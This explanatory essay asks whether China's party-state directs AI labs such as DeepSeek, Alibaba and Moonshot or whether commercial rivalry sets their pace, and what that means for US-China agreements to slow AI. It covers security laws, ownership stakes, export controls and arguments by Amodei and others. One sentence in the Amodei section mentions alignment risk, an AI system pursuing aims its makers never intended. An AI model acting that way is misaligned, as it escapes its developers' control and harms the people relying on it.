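# Chinese state control over AI companies and the prospects for restraint

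## The question, the companies and the government bodies

Companies build most of China's advanced AI models, under a government with wide powers over business. The Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it leads (together, the party-state) decide which chatbots may launch and what they may tell the public. Officials have also blocked foreign takeovers and drafted export controls on AI technology. Yet Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and a dozen or so others compete for users, investors and staff much as American firms do. Observers disagree about whether state control or competition better explains the companies' behavior. Some see an interstate race, in which governments set the goal and the pace and the labs (the companies or company divisions that train large AI models) carry out the plan. Others see commercial racing, in which labs hurry and take risks to avoid losing customers,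 investors or staff to one another, and the government intervenes occasionally.

The answer matters for anyone who wants to slow AI development, as several heads of US labs proposed in 2026. If Beijing commands the Chinese labs, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on terms and check each other's compliance, and the Chinese labs would comply. If Beijing does not command them, a Chinese government body would also have to write rules, inspect the labs and punish violations, because each lab would still have reason to fear that a Chinese rival was pressing ahead. Officials might also be able to do all of this but see no reason to.

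A distinction that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes drew in *Leviathan* (1651) helps to separate the two kinds of race. In chapter 13, he argues that people without a "common power" over them, a condition philosophers now call the state of nature, would live in war, by which he means a settled readiness to fight as much as the fighting itself. Distrust alone can start such a war, even if nobody is wicked, because a person who expects an attack does best to strike first. They can escape this if everyone hands their power to a sovereign, a single ruler or assembly strong enough to make them all keep their promises. But nobody stands above the sovereigns, so they go on facing each other in "the state and posture of gladiators".

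The same reasoning applies to labs as to people. The Chinese government could in principle hold DeepSeek and Alibaba to the same limit, so that neither loses by keeping to it. The US government could do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic. No government has that power over both DeepSeek and OpenAI, so the strength of a promise between China and the United States depends only on how well each side can verify the other's compliance and threaten retaliation.

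The comparison is limited because Hobbes's sovereign stops subjects from killing and robbing each other but does not stop them from competing in business. Hobbes counted industry and trade among the benefits of peace. A government that keeps order may still welcome competition between its labs, so the Chinese state's power over its labs does not by itself show that it will restrain them from competing.

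Whether a government can forbid, whether it routinely gives orders, and whether it has the will to restrain are separate questions. A government may be able to close any lab in the country and still let the labs choose their own products. It may order a lab to go faster. It may also restrain labs energetically for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, such as keeping chatbots from giving politically awkward answers. Many loose arguments about China treat evidence of the power to forbid as evidence of the other two.

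### Direction, veto and three kinds of limit

Direction here means the state telling a lab what to build, with what and when, as when an official orders a start-up to train its next model on Chinese chips and to finish by spring. A veto is the state forbidding or undoing something a lab has chosen to do, as when a regulator refuses to let a finished chatbot launch. The distinction depends on whether the plan was the state's or the lab's.

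Some cases fall in between. 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*, a report in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, described a notice in which seven Chinese ministries, including the industry ministry, said they would choose 24 projects in six fields, including AI, by open competition. The ministries set the topics, but a firm that dislikes them can stay out and forgo the support. A veto can also shape plans before anyone uses it, since a lab that expects a refusal may decide not to build something.

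Content limits restrict what a model may say to the public. Users encounter them when a Chinese chatbot declines a question about politics. Sheehan (2024) found in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that party-state worries about online content prompted China's earliest rules on algorithms. The rules on AI-generated media that regulators signed in November 2022, for instance, forbid providers to produce "fake news" and require them to keep to "the correct political direction".

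Limits on outflow are rules that keep people, ownership, technology or model weights in China. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on its developer's own servers. The controls would therefore affect a Kenyan bank that wants to run a controlled model on its own machines, but not a student in Nairobi who opens DeepSeek's website.

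Six days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another start-up, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted the account's assurance that companies could carry on commercialising "as usual". Controls of this sort can strictly limit where a technology goes without limiting how powerful it becomes.

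Limits on development are rules on what capabilities a lab may create, or how fast. A ban on training any model that can break into a power grid would be one, and people who want to slow AI have this kind of limit in mind. Limits on releases or exports are easy to mistake for limits on development. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The firms made these cuts to the versions they released, and the government proposal that preceded the cuts was about exports, so neither shows what a lab may build and keep to itself.

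### The labs and their owners

Three of the most important labs belong to platform companies, large internet groups that can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba, a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Its main rivals of similar size are ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hy models. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in several of the start-ups they compete with.

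DeepSeek, the best known of the start-ups, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged that it rose with little or no direct state support. They noted that Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had won attention.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. Liang had held nearly 90% of the company until then, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, and he put in about $3 billion himself. The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in about $150 million, although it had at one stage planned to lead the round. Most other investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes;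 only the state fund kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. At a valuation above $50 billion, $150 million buys less than 0.3% of the company, so the fund's votes can have little effect. If the stake gives officials any hold over DeepSeek, it is probably through access and information.

More state money followed in the autumn, when DeepSeek raised another $15 billion, nearly double its initial target, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), drawing on company-registry records, lists two state-owned telephone carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek had enough willing backers to survive without the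 carriers' money, which makes their presence harder to explain. Liang may have wanted allies in the state sector or thought it unwise to turn the carriers away.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models, in 2023. He is a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Google and Meta. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital. *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, put the company's value at about $50 billion. 민 wrote that the state AI fund reportedly joined a funding round in the summer as a major investor.

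Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has the closest ties to the state of the four companies. It came out of Tsinghua University, and its funders include state entities, Alibaba and Tencent. Its share prospectus shows many public-sector customers, according to *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Based on the newsletter's figures, telecoms firms, most of them state-owned in China, and other public-sector clients accounted for 43% of what Z.ai earned from installing models on customers' own premises in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax has taken less government money and sells chat, music and video tools to consumers, particularly outside China. The two companies listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, according to Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*.

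State laboratories are the remaining type. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has registered its own AI tools, and Meinhardt and colleagues also mention the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they class with non-profit and university-based labs. State laboratories make up a modest share of the whole. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the consultancy Trivium China, examines the cyberspace regulator's public list of 3,739 generative AI tools, complete to April 2025, and traces about 22% of them to owners with ties to the state. Trivium used automated queries and checked only a sample of the results. It classified ByteDance and Huawei as private, though it acknowledged that many would disagree.

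The definition is also broad. A company qualifies as state-affiliated if a state fund holds any equity in it alongside private owners. DeepSeek would now qualify, though Liang controls it as firmly as before. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to who controls a Chinese lab. The state owns little of the leading labs, and its power over them comes mostly from its role as regulator.

### The government bodies

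The Party centre, meaning Xi Jinping and the leadership around him, is the highest authority. Sheehan concluded that Xi sets the general direction and is the final backstop for decisions, but does not appear to write AI rules himself. Mid-level officials write them, with a surprising amount of input from academics, journalists and the companies' own policy staff. Lobbying by technology firms, for example, helped persuade regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis" in the 2022 rules. Sheehan was writing in February 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, and the leadership may well take a closer interest now. In either case, no lab could expect to defy an order from this level.

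The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content, and labs with public products deal with it more than with any other government body. It led the drafting of the early AI rules and runs the registrations that a chatbot needs before launch, so it can keep a product off the market. The police and industry ministries co-signed those rules, and the market regulator signed one set.

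The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and can stop a lab from sending technology abroad. Ding and Anderson reported that under the ministry's October draft, even an ordinary language model could face restrictions on overseas deployment if officials deemed it "world-leading".

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, recently became relevant to the question of restraint. In early November 2026 one of its officials said China intended to build security measures into the development process itself, and the agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. This is the only power mentioned so far that would apply to a lab's work before there is a product to license or export, and at the time of that statement it was still a plan.

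The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology mostly works by encouragement, as do provincial and city governments. The ministry uses competitions for project support like the one described above. Meinhardt and colleagues found that some local governments offer money and favourable policies to developers of open models. Local governments are also customers, and by one count from March 2025, at least 72 of their agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems. A province can help or hinder a lab, but nearly 80% of the registered tools in Trivium's data came from five places (Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu), so only a few provincial governments have much of an AI industry to influence.

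### Evidence from unnamed sources

Published rules, registry records and share prospectuses show what the state may do and what it owns. They show little of state guidance, the unpublished instructions and advice that officials give companies without issuing a formal rule. Evidence of this guidance comes largely from press reports that quote anonymous sources, and the companies seldom comment. The reported travel limits on some DeepSeek executives are one example.

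Reports based on unnamed sources can be accurate. In July 2026 Reuters cited such sources in reporting that officials led by MOFCOM were discussing restrictions on China's most advanced models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) repeated the story and kept the caveat that the measures might never take effect. Three months later MOFCOM published its draft. But plans can change even when a source describes them accurately. The state fund, for example, did intend to lead DeepSeek's first funding round but did not end up doing so.

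Repeated reports can also mislead. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg article that mentioned a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Bloomberg took that from The Information, so all three reports may rely on a single set of sources. Reporters may never learn of an instruction that a lab quietly obeys, so the scarcity of stories about Beijing telling labs what to build is weaker evidence against state direction than it would be in a country with a freer press.

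## The view that Beijing directs the competition

Many American officials and AI executives regard China's labs as parts of one national effort under the Communist Party. No single writer sets the case out in full, but it comes to three claims about China and a conclusion:

1. Chinese law lets the Party compel any company to help it.
2. The Party has made leadership in AI a national goal.
3. Chinese companies do what officials tell them to do.
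4. So the speed at which a Chinese lab develops AI is the state's choice.

The second claim is the easiest to document. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to that plan. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements. They could just as easily mistake those ambitions for instructions to companies, but a national goal is very different from a company's schedule.

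American public bodies have often written as if it were settled that Beijing directs the competition. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The House select committee on competition with China called DeepSeek "the CCP's latest tool" in the title of its April 2025 report. According to George Washington University, Strider Technologies, an intelligence firm, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, warned of a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI.

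Some people who promote this view benefit from it, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US lab Anthropic, has drawn the most direct link between this view and the question of slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that labs should advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It proposes three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones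 as far as possible, with attention to verification.

Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as far as their companies' lead allowed, and he was thinking mainly of their lead over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If they slowed by more than that, he wrote, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two results he feared. The Chinese projects might run the alignment risks that he says US companies are preventing (the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended). If they got past those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

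If US labs are eight months ahead, they could lose six months to extra safety work and still lead by two, but losing ten would put them two months behind. This is why Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible and supports continued limits on chip sales to China.

The calculation would give the same result if no official had ever spoken to a Chinese lab. It assumes only that the Chinese labs keep going while the American ones slow down, and ordinary commercial competition would be enough to keep the Chinese labs going. The phrase "CCP-associated" matters to the other parts of his argument. A private company's lead becomes a military danger to democracies if the Party can get hold of the model, and a deal with Beijing can slow the Chinese labs if the Party can make them comply. Both claims depend on the Party having power over the companies, but not on it already deciding how fast they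 work.

The sum also assumes that Chinese labs would keep their speed while American ones slowed down. Anthropic, Amodei's own company, has given a reason to doubt this. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, attributes the small gap between the two countries to Chinese talent, loopholes in US chip controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese labs with less to copy, and they would slow down somewhat too. It is unclear by how much, because they do research of their own and would still have the American models already on the market. When three US security agencies made a similar charge about distillation in September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's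 *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Bauschard broadly agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but thinks the argument that a lead in AI would bring domination is weak. A country with a better model still has to find minerals, train soldiers and run factories to build drones, and a lead of a few months on a benchmark may be gone with the next release.

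### What the security laws require of a lab

The first claim rests mainly on three statutes. People who hold this view most often cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies risk up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

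If an intelligence agency asked DeepSeek for a foreign official's chat history, or for engineers to adapt a model to sort intercepted messages, the company could not safely refuse and could not tell its users. An agency could probably also get the weights of an unreleased model for intelligence purposes under the same articles. The duty covers only intelligence work, and intelligence agencies can invoke it but economic planners cannot. The articles do not require a lab to train a larger model, meet a deadline or drop a product line.

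The limits are loose, however, and the law does not define "necessary". CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, carried by an Indian research centre, says that between the May 2017 draft and the final text the drafters softened some duties and made it less clear whom they cover, but still left "serious new security obligations". This vagueness favours the agencies, since a company has little hope of persuading a Chinese court to read the law narrowly. The agencies' purposes are also broad. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, notes that the law has them support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests.

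The second statute is broader. In China Daily's English text, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 77 obliges citizens and organisations to give the police, the state security agencies and the military "necessary" support, and Article 79 obliges companies to cooperate when government departments take security measures. Article 2 defines national security broadly enough to include sustainable economic development, so an official could describe almost any demand as a matter of security.

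Even so, the articles closest to AI development do not give labs orders. Article 24 commits the government to a policy of speeding up "core" technologies that China controls itself. Article 59 gives the state a power to forbid, through security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and internet products. If officials applied Article 79 to a lab's research, the phrase "security measures" would fit an order to stop or take precautions better than an order to hurry.

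The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires anyone whom state security officers question in an espionage case to answer truthfully (Article 32). Article 4 defines espionage to include illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article" that relates to national security. This could matter to Amodei's plan, because a Chinese lab would want clear permission before opening its training records to foreign evaluators.

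### Obedience without ownership

People who think Beijing directs the competition can reply that statutes are the least important means of state control. Officials can withhold a licence, open a tax inquiry or invite a founder to a meeting, so a sensible founder will comply before anyone cites Article 14.

People who hold this view often cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within weeks regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, his payments company, and Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Ma's disappearance was "essentially the end of any dissent or pushback" from technology companies over helping the security services. He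 concluded that any Chinese technology with military uses will end up in military hands. In written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) described the choice as between AI from democracies with the rule of law and AI from authoritarian states.

The Ma case is strong evidence that Chinese founders fear the state. But the regulators mainly stopped a share sale that Ma wanted, and they did not tell Alibaba what to build. Chhabra's claim is also narrower than the third premise, because a company could give the army whatever it asks for and still decide for itself when to train its next model.

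Academic work on Chinese business supports part of this view. The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that outsiders put too much weight on whether a Chinese company is state-owned or private. They found that large companies of both kinds depend on the state for access to markets and subsidies, and carry out government policy. The founders or controllers of nearly all the biggest private firms had held seats in bodies such as legislatures and advisory congresses. On this account, Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek's shares does not show that the company is independent, because he still needs licences, data centres and the goodwill of officials who could obstruct his business.

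People who think Beijing directs the competition tend to leave out part of Milhaupt and Zheng's argument. Milhaupt and Zheng thought that managers of state-owned firms often had more freedom from the government than their formal status suggested. They also described companies courting officials for their own advantage, so influence ran in both directions. A founder who sits in a legislature may be there to take instructions, but he may equally be there to win contracts and protection.

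The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai extended this point in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), arguing that China under Xi has moved beyond ordinary state capitalism, in which the state acts mainly as an owner and investor seeking growth. In their view, the Party now puts its own political survival first. It reaches further into markets, blurs the line between state and private firms, and treats foreign companies politically. Its tools include Party committees inside firms and small state shareholdings.

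This theory offers the best scholarly support for the directed view because it explains how a private company can be answerable to the Party without any formal order. But a Party that cares most about survival will put loyalty and public order first. It may also want faster AI, but the theory does not imply this, and at times the Party might prefer caution.

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai added in a later article that, because of this blurring, foreign governments cannot tell which Chinese companies act for the state, so they restrict all of them. They wrote that Beijing then takes the restrictions as proof of hostility and tightens its hold on the companies. The response to Amodei's essay fits this pattern, with KPBS reporting that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. If the cycle continues, the view that Beijing directs the competition could become more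 accurate, partly because Americans acted on it.

### Whether the power to compel sets the pace

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a lab would obey if the state told it how fast to go. Concluding that the state sets the pace also requires evidence that the state has given such an order.

Beijing's power to stop DeepSeek does not show that it directs the company. A government that could stop DeepSeek and does not has, in a sense, chosen to let it continue, and it is fair to hold that government responsible for the choice. But the US president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, and in 2023 Joe Biden used the same law to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. That did not mean he was setting OpenAI's pace. Beijing's power is much greater, because American companies can fight such orders in court with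 some hope of winning and Chinese companies have no such hope, but this difference does not show that Beijing uses its power to direct the competition.

Some of the best evidence against the view that Beijing directs the competition comes from people who hold it. Anthropic's *2028* paper describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Party, but says that a shortage of computing power is what holds them back. Beijing did not choose that shortage and would gladly end it. The paper also predicts that a close contest would press "private AI firms in the US and China" to release products faster, and it describes Chinese labs as "choosing" to keep their best models closed. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, from early 2025, Amodei listed DeepSeek as a possible addition to the companies able to train leading models, alongside OpenAI and Google.

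Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software for DeepSeek, has explained his own pace in similar terms. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he said he expected AI to match his work within a year. He kept going because, if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. He did not mention the government as a reason for hurrying. His account is limited evidence, since one engineer may know nothing of what officials tell his employer, and Liu joked in the same post about getting past the censors.

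China has run technology programs that the state plainly directed. Mao Zedong and the Party leadership decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb. In late 1962 they set up a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai to direct the program, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Showing that the state directs AI in the same way would require similar evidence, such as a capability target that officials gave to a particular lab or a date by which they expected a model. Officials rarely publish such things, so the evidence would have to be indirect. For example, several labs might change their release plans in the same week for no commercial reason, or officials might move chips from one lab to another to speed up a chosen project.

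The most telling cases would be those in which the state and the company wanted different things. Beijing and Moonshot both want strong Chinese models, so Moonshot's progress would look the same whether or not anyone had ordered it. Officials seem to have overridden what people in the industry wanted in the reported travel curbs on DeepSeek staff and the blocked sale of the start-up Manus to Meta, but both measures served to keep people or businesses in China. The directed view would be supported if officials had made a lab train a model faster than it wished, or give up a profitable line of work for one the state preferred.

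## The view that the companies race each other for customers

A second group of observers thinks commercial rivalry is enough to make Chinese labs hurry, without any order from Beijing. Nobody has produced an order telling a lab how fast to work. These observers think the state still matters to the labs as a licensing authority, a source of subsidies and a customer, but that the labs adapt to it much as they adapt to the shortage of chips.

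*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) gives the bluntest version of this view. Its author, David Lin, is a former CIA analyst who now advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that had helped to warn of a "state-directed campaign". Lin argues that China's progress in AI came from thousands of firms fighting over the same market, and that Beijing's plans describe intentions. In his account, Washington read China's 2017 AI plan, saw that Beijing has the legal means to compel its firms, and concluded that industrial policy explains the country's progress, which in his words "mistakes the frame for the picture".

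Chinese commentators call this involution (*neijuan*), competition so fierce that everyone works harder and hardly anyone gains. Lin describes labs cutting prices until margins vanish and hiring away each other's researchers. He also uses involution to explain conduct that the US government usually blames on the Chinese government. He argues that Chinese labs publish their weights because they have too few chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres. Developers can then run the models in theirs, and the labs can look for income from the business that grows up around the models. He sees chip smuggling and training on the outputs of American models as extensions of how Chinese firms compete at home.

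If Lin is right, export controls and blacklists aimed at a central plan will miss much of what firms do to survive. He still wants tight controls on advanced chips, but he would concentrate blacklists and investment screening on the firms most closely tied to the state. He would judge those ties by how much a firm depends on government contracts, which official posts its staff hold, and whether it sells the state something it cannot get elsewhere.

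His claim is weaker than the metaphor suggests. He writes that market forces drive Chinese AI "as much" as state direction does, and one of his examples of involution is a rivalry between governments. He says more than thirty provincial governments back their own AI firms, and Anhui's government cites regional competition in its development plan as the reason for its investments. Anhui's money is state money, even if nobody in Beijing told the province to spend it. The rivalry between provinces is evidence against a single national effort, but it also means the contest is not purely commercial.

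### A government that works like a platform

*China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) offers a model in which state money and private rivalry are compatible. S. Alex Yang, who teaches management at London Business School, and Angela Huyue Zhang, who teaches law at the University of Southern California, compare the Chinese government to a platform company such as Apple or Nvidia.

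In Yang and Zhang's account, the Chinese government names its priority fields, opens zones for experiments, helps firms win public contracts, coordinates technical standards and gives regulatory support. Private firms then enter and compete, which improves the products and lowers their cost. Apple plays a similar role with the iPhone. It builds the phone and the programming tools and decides what an app may do, while outside developers write most of the apps and compete for users.

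Robotaxis are an example of this. Baidu, the search-engine company, received China's first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022. Government pilot schemes let firms put cars on the road, and the driving data they collected made the cars more reliable. Within three years Chinese robotaxi firms had expanded to more than 20 cities at home and into the Middle East and Europe. The government had to choose the field, but it did not have to know which firm would do best, whereas a central planner would have picked one producer, set the number of cars and fixed the date.

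The model differs from a free market too, because the government does not treat the firms' profits as the main measure of success. Yang and Zhang think the value goes to the country as a whole, through lower costs, integrated supply chains and faster learning. Many Chinese solar firms are struggling financially, while China controls more than 80% of the solar-panel supply chain. Yang and Zhang expect AI to follow a similar course, with labs under financial pressure while their open models spread quickly.

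Comparing Beijing to a platform owner such as Apple weakens the hope that it will restrain its labs. A platform owner gains when the firms on it compete hard, because users get more for less, so Apple has little reason to ask game developers to slow down. But Apple can also remove an app it dislikes. The comparison suggests that Beijing could stop a lab but would usually be content to let it run. Yang and Zhang note that Beijing has at times stepped in to curb "excessive competition", but it did so because margins were thin, not to prevent a dangerous product.

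Yang and Zhang's evidence is also better for cars and robots than for chatbots. Baidu needed permission to drive on public streets. Makers of humanoid robots needed common standards, and the authorities brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to write them. Moonshot can train its next Kimi model without such permission or standards. For language models, Yang and Zhang cite official guidelines on training data and a national computing grid that the industry ministry is building, but they do not claim that these have determined which lab leads.

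### What the state owns, subsidises and buys

Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, checked parts of this picture against company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy papers, supplemented by press reports and a few interviews. Their study, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (*Law, Innovation and Technology*, 2025), examines the state in turn as an investor, a regulator and a buyer.

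One study found that the Chinese state usually owns little or no stake in the country's leading AI companies. It covered 15 firms that the Ministry of Science and Technology named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The state's average stake was 6.17%. Ten of the firms had no state shareholding, and one, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, accounts for nearly half of the total.

The state can still influence such firms. When a subsidiary of the state-owned carrier China Mobile bought shares in iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, iFlytek set up a board committee to advise on long-term strategy and research priorities, with a seat for the carrier's nominee. State bodies also hold "golden shares", stakes of around 1% that carry special rights, such as a veto over investment plans or senior appointments. A fund that the CAC controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of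 Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and Lim's table gives zero for both groups because it generally counts shares in the parent company. The 6.17% average therefore understates the state's involvement.

The sample includes an insurer and a tutoring company but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The results are still relevant to those three companies. A ministry chose the sampled firms to lead national AI projects, and if the state rarely owned much of even these firms, its small holding in DeepSeek is not unusual.

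The regulatory findings mostly concern local governments, which rely more on financial support than on commands. Guizhou, a poor inland province, attracted Tencent and Alibaba Cloud by offering cheap electricity and land for data centres. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for AI research and model training. Local officials have a personal stake because their superiors assess them partly on growth and technological upgrading.

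For the same reason, local governments sometimes enforce rules loosely. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis before China had a national law on who is liable when one crashes. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and one hit a pedestrian that year. Meituan, a food-delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Firms also press for the rules they want. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars.

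These cases are more relevant to restraint than the ownership figures are, because a national limit on what labs may build might depend partly on local officials who gain from having a successful lab in their city. Those officials could be as indulgent towards the lab as Wuhan was towards Baidu. The risk is smaller if a central body such as the CAC deals with the labs itself, as it already does when it licenses chatbots.

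Cheng and Lim dispute the popular argument that Chinese AI firms benefit from reusing surveillance data they get through state contracts. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues had found that firms with police contracts went on to innovate more, and attributed much of the gain to such data. Cheng and Lim read contracts that forbid firms to reuse it. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to railway police in Nanjing, had to hand over its custom source code, keep no copies, and return and delete the data. Huawei, which runs a government cloud service in Sichuan, risks a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it fails to return and destroy the data it handled.

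Firms also have their own reasons to avoid using government data. They can train on public datasets, data they already own or synthetic data, such as artificially generated faces, without the legal risk. A chip engineer at one of the champions told Cheng and Lim that companies would rather not risk breaking the law. Cheng and Lim suspect that the extra patents come from government money and from adapting products to officials' requests.

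Contracts record what a firm promised, which may differ from what it did. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that founders or senior executives might have informal arrangements that no public document mentions. The tenders also include demands that come close to state direction. In 2022 a Shanghai district asked for a system that could process 96 video streams at once and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99% accuracy. But a company that disliked the specification could decline to bid, and ordering a video-surveillance system is very different from telling a lab to train a larger general-purpose model.

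Cheng and Lim call the arrangement "subtle and collaborative". They found few commands, which supports Lin's view. They also think that firms with state-linked directors or investors often adjust their plans to what they expect officials to want, which supports those who see Beijing's influence everywhere. They do not document a case in which a director or a golden share changed a firm's research plan.

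### Which race the Chinese labs are running

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the contest between the US and China for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". He also concludes, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the story of China racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds that many of these actors stand to gain investment or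 lighter regulation from it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh explains why he thinks China is not in this race in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China written with the researcher Kristy Loke. The article reports that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and he and Loke saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Government policy aimed instead at spreading AI through the economy.

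This evidence is about the government, and the labs may have different goals. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, agrees that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American ones do, but names two exceptions, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who run two of China's most important labs. If they are pursuing AGI and their government is not, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is mainly American is too narrow. This would be an even bigger problem for the directed view, because Liang and Wu would be pursuing a goal that Beijing had not set.

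Chan thinks Chinese firms mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses. To improve efficiency, DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others in a text, and Moonshot trains with less precise numbers that take up less memory. To increase adoption, firms give their models away and charge for help in using them. The physical products include robots, cars and a phone that ByteDance made with the manufacturer ZTE, whose AI assistant can operate apps for the phone's owner. Such phones have had trouble accessing WeChat, which belongs to ByteDance's rival Tencent.

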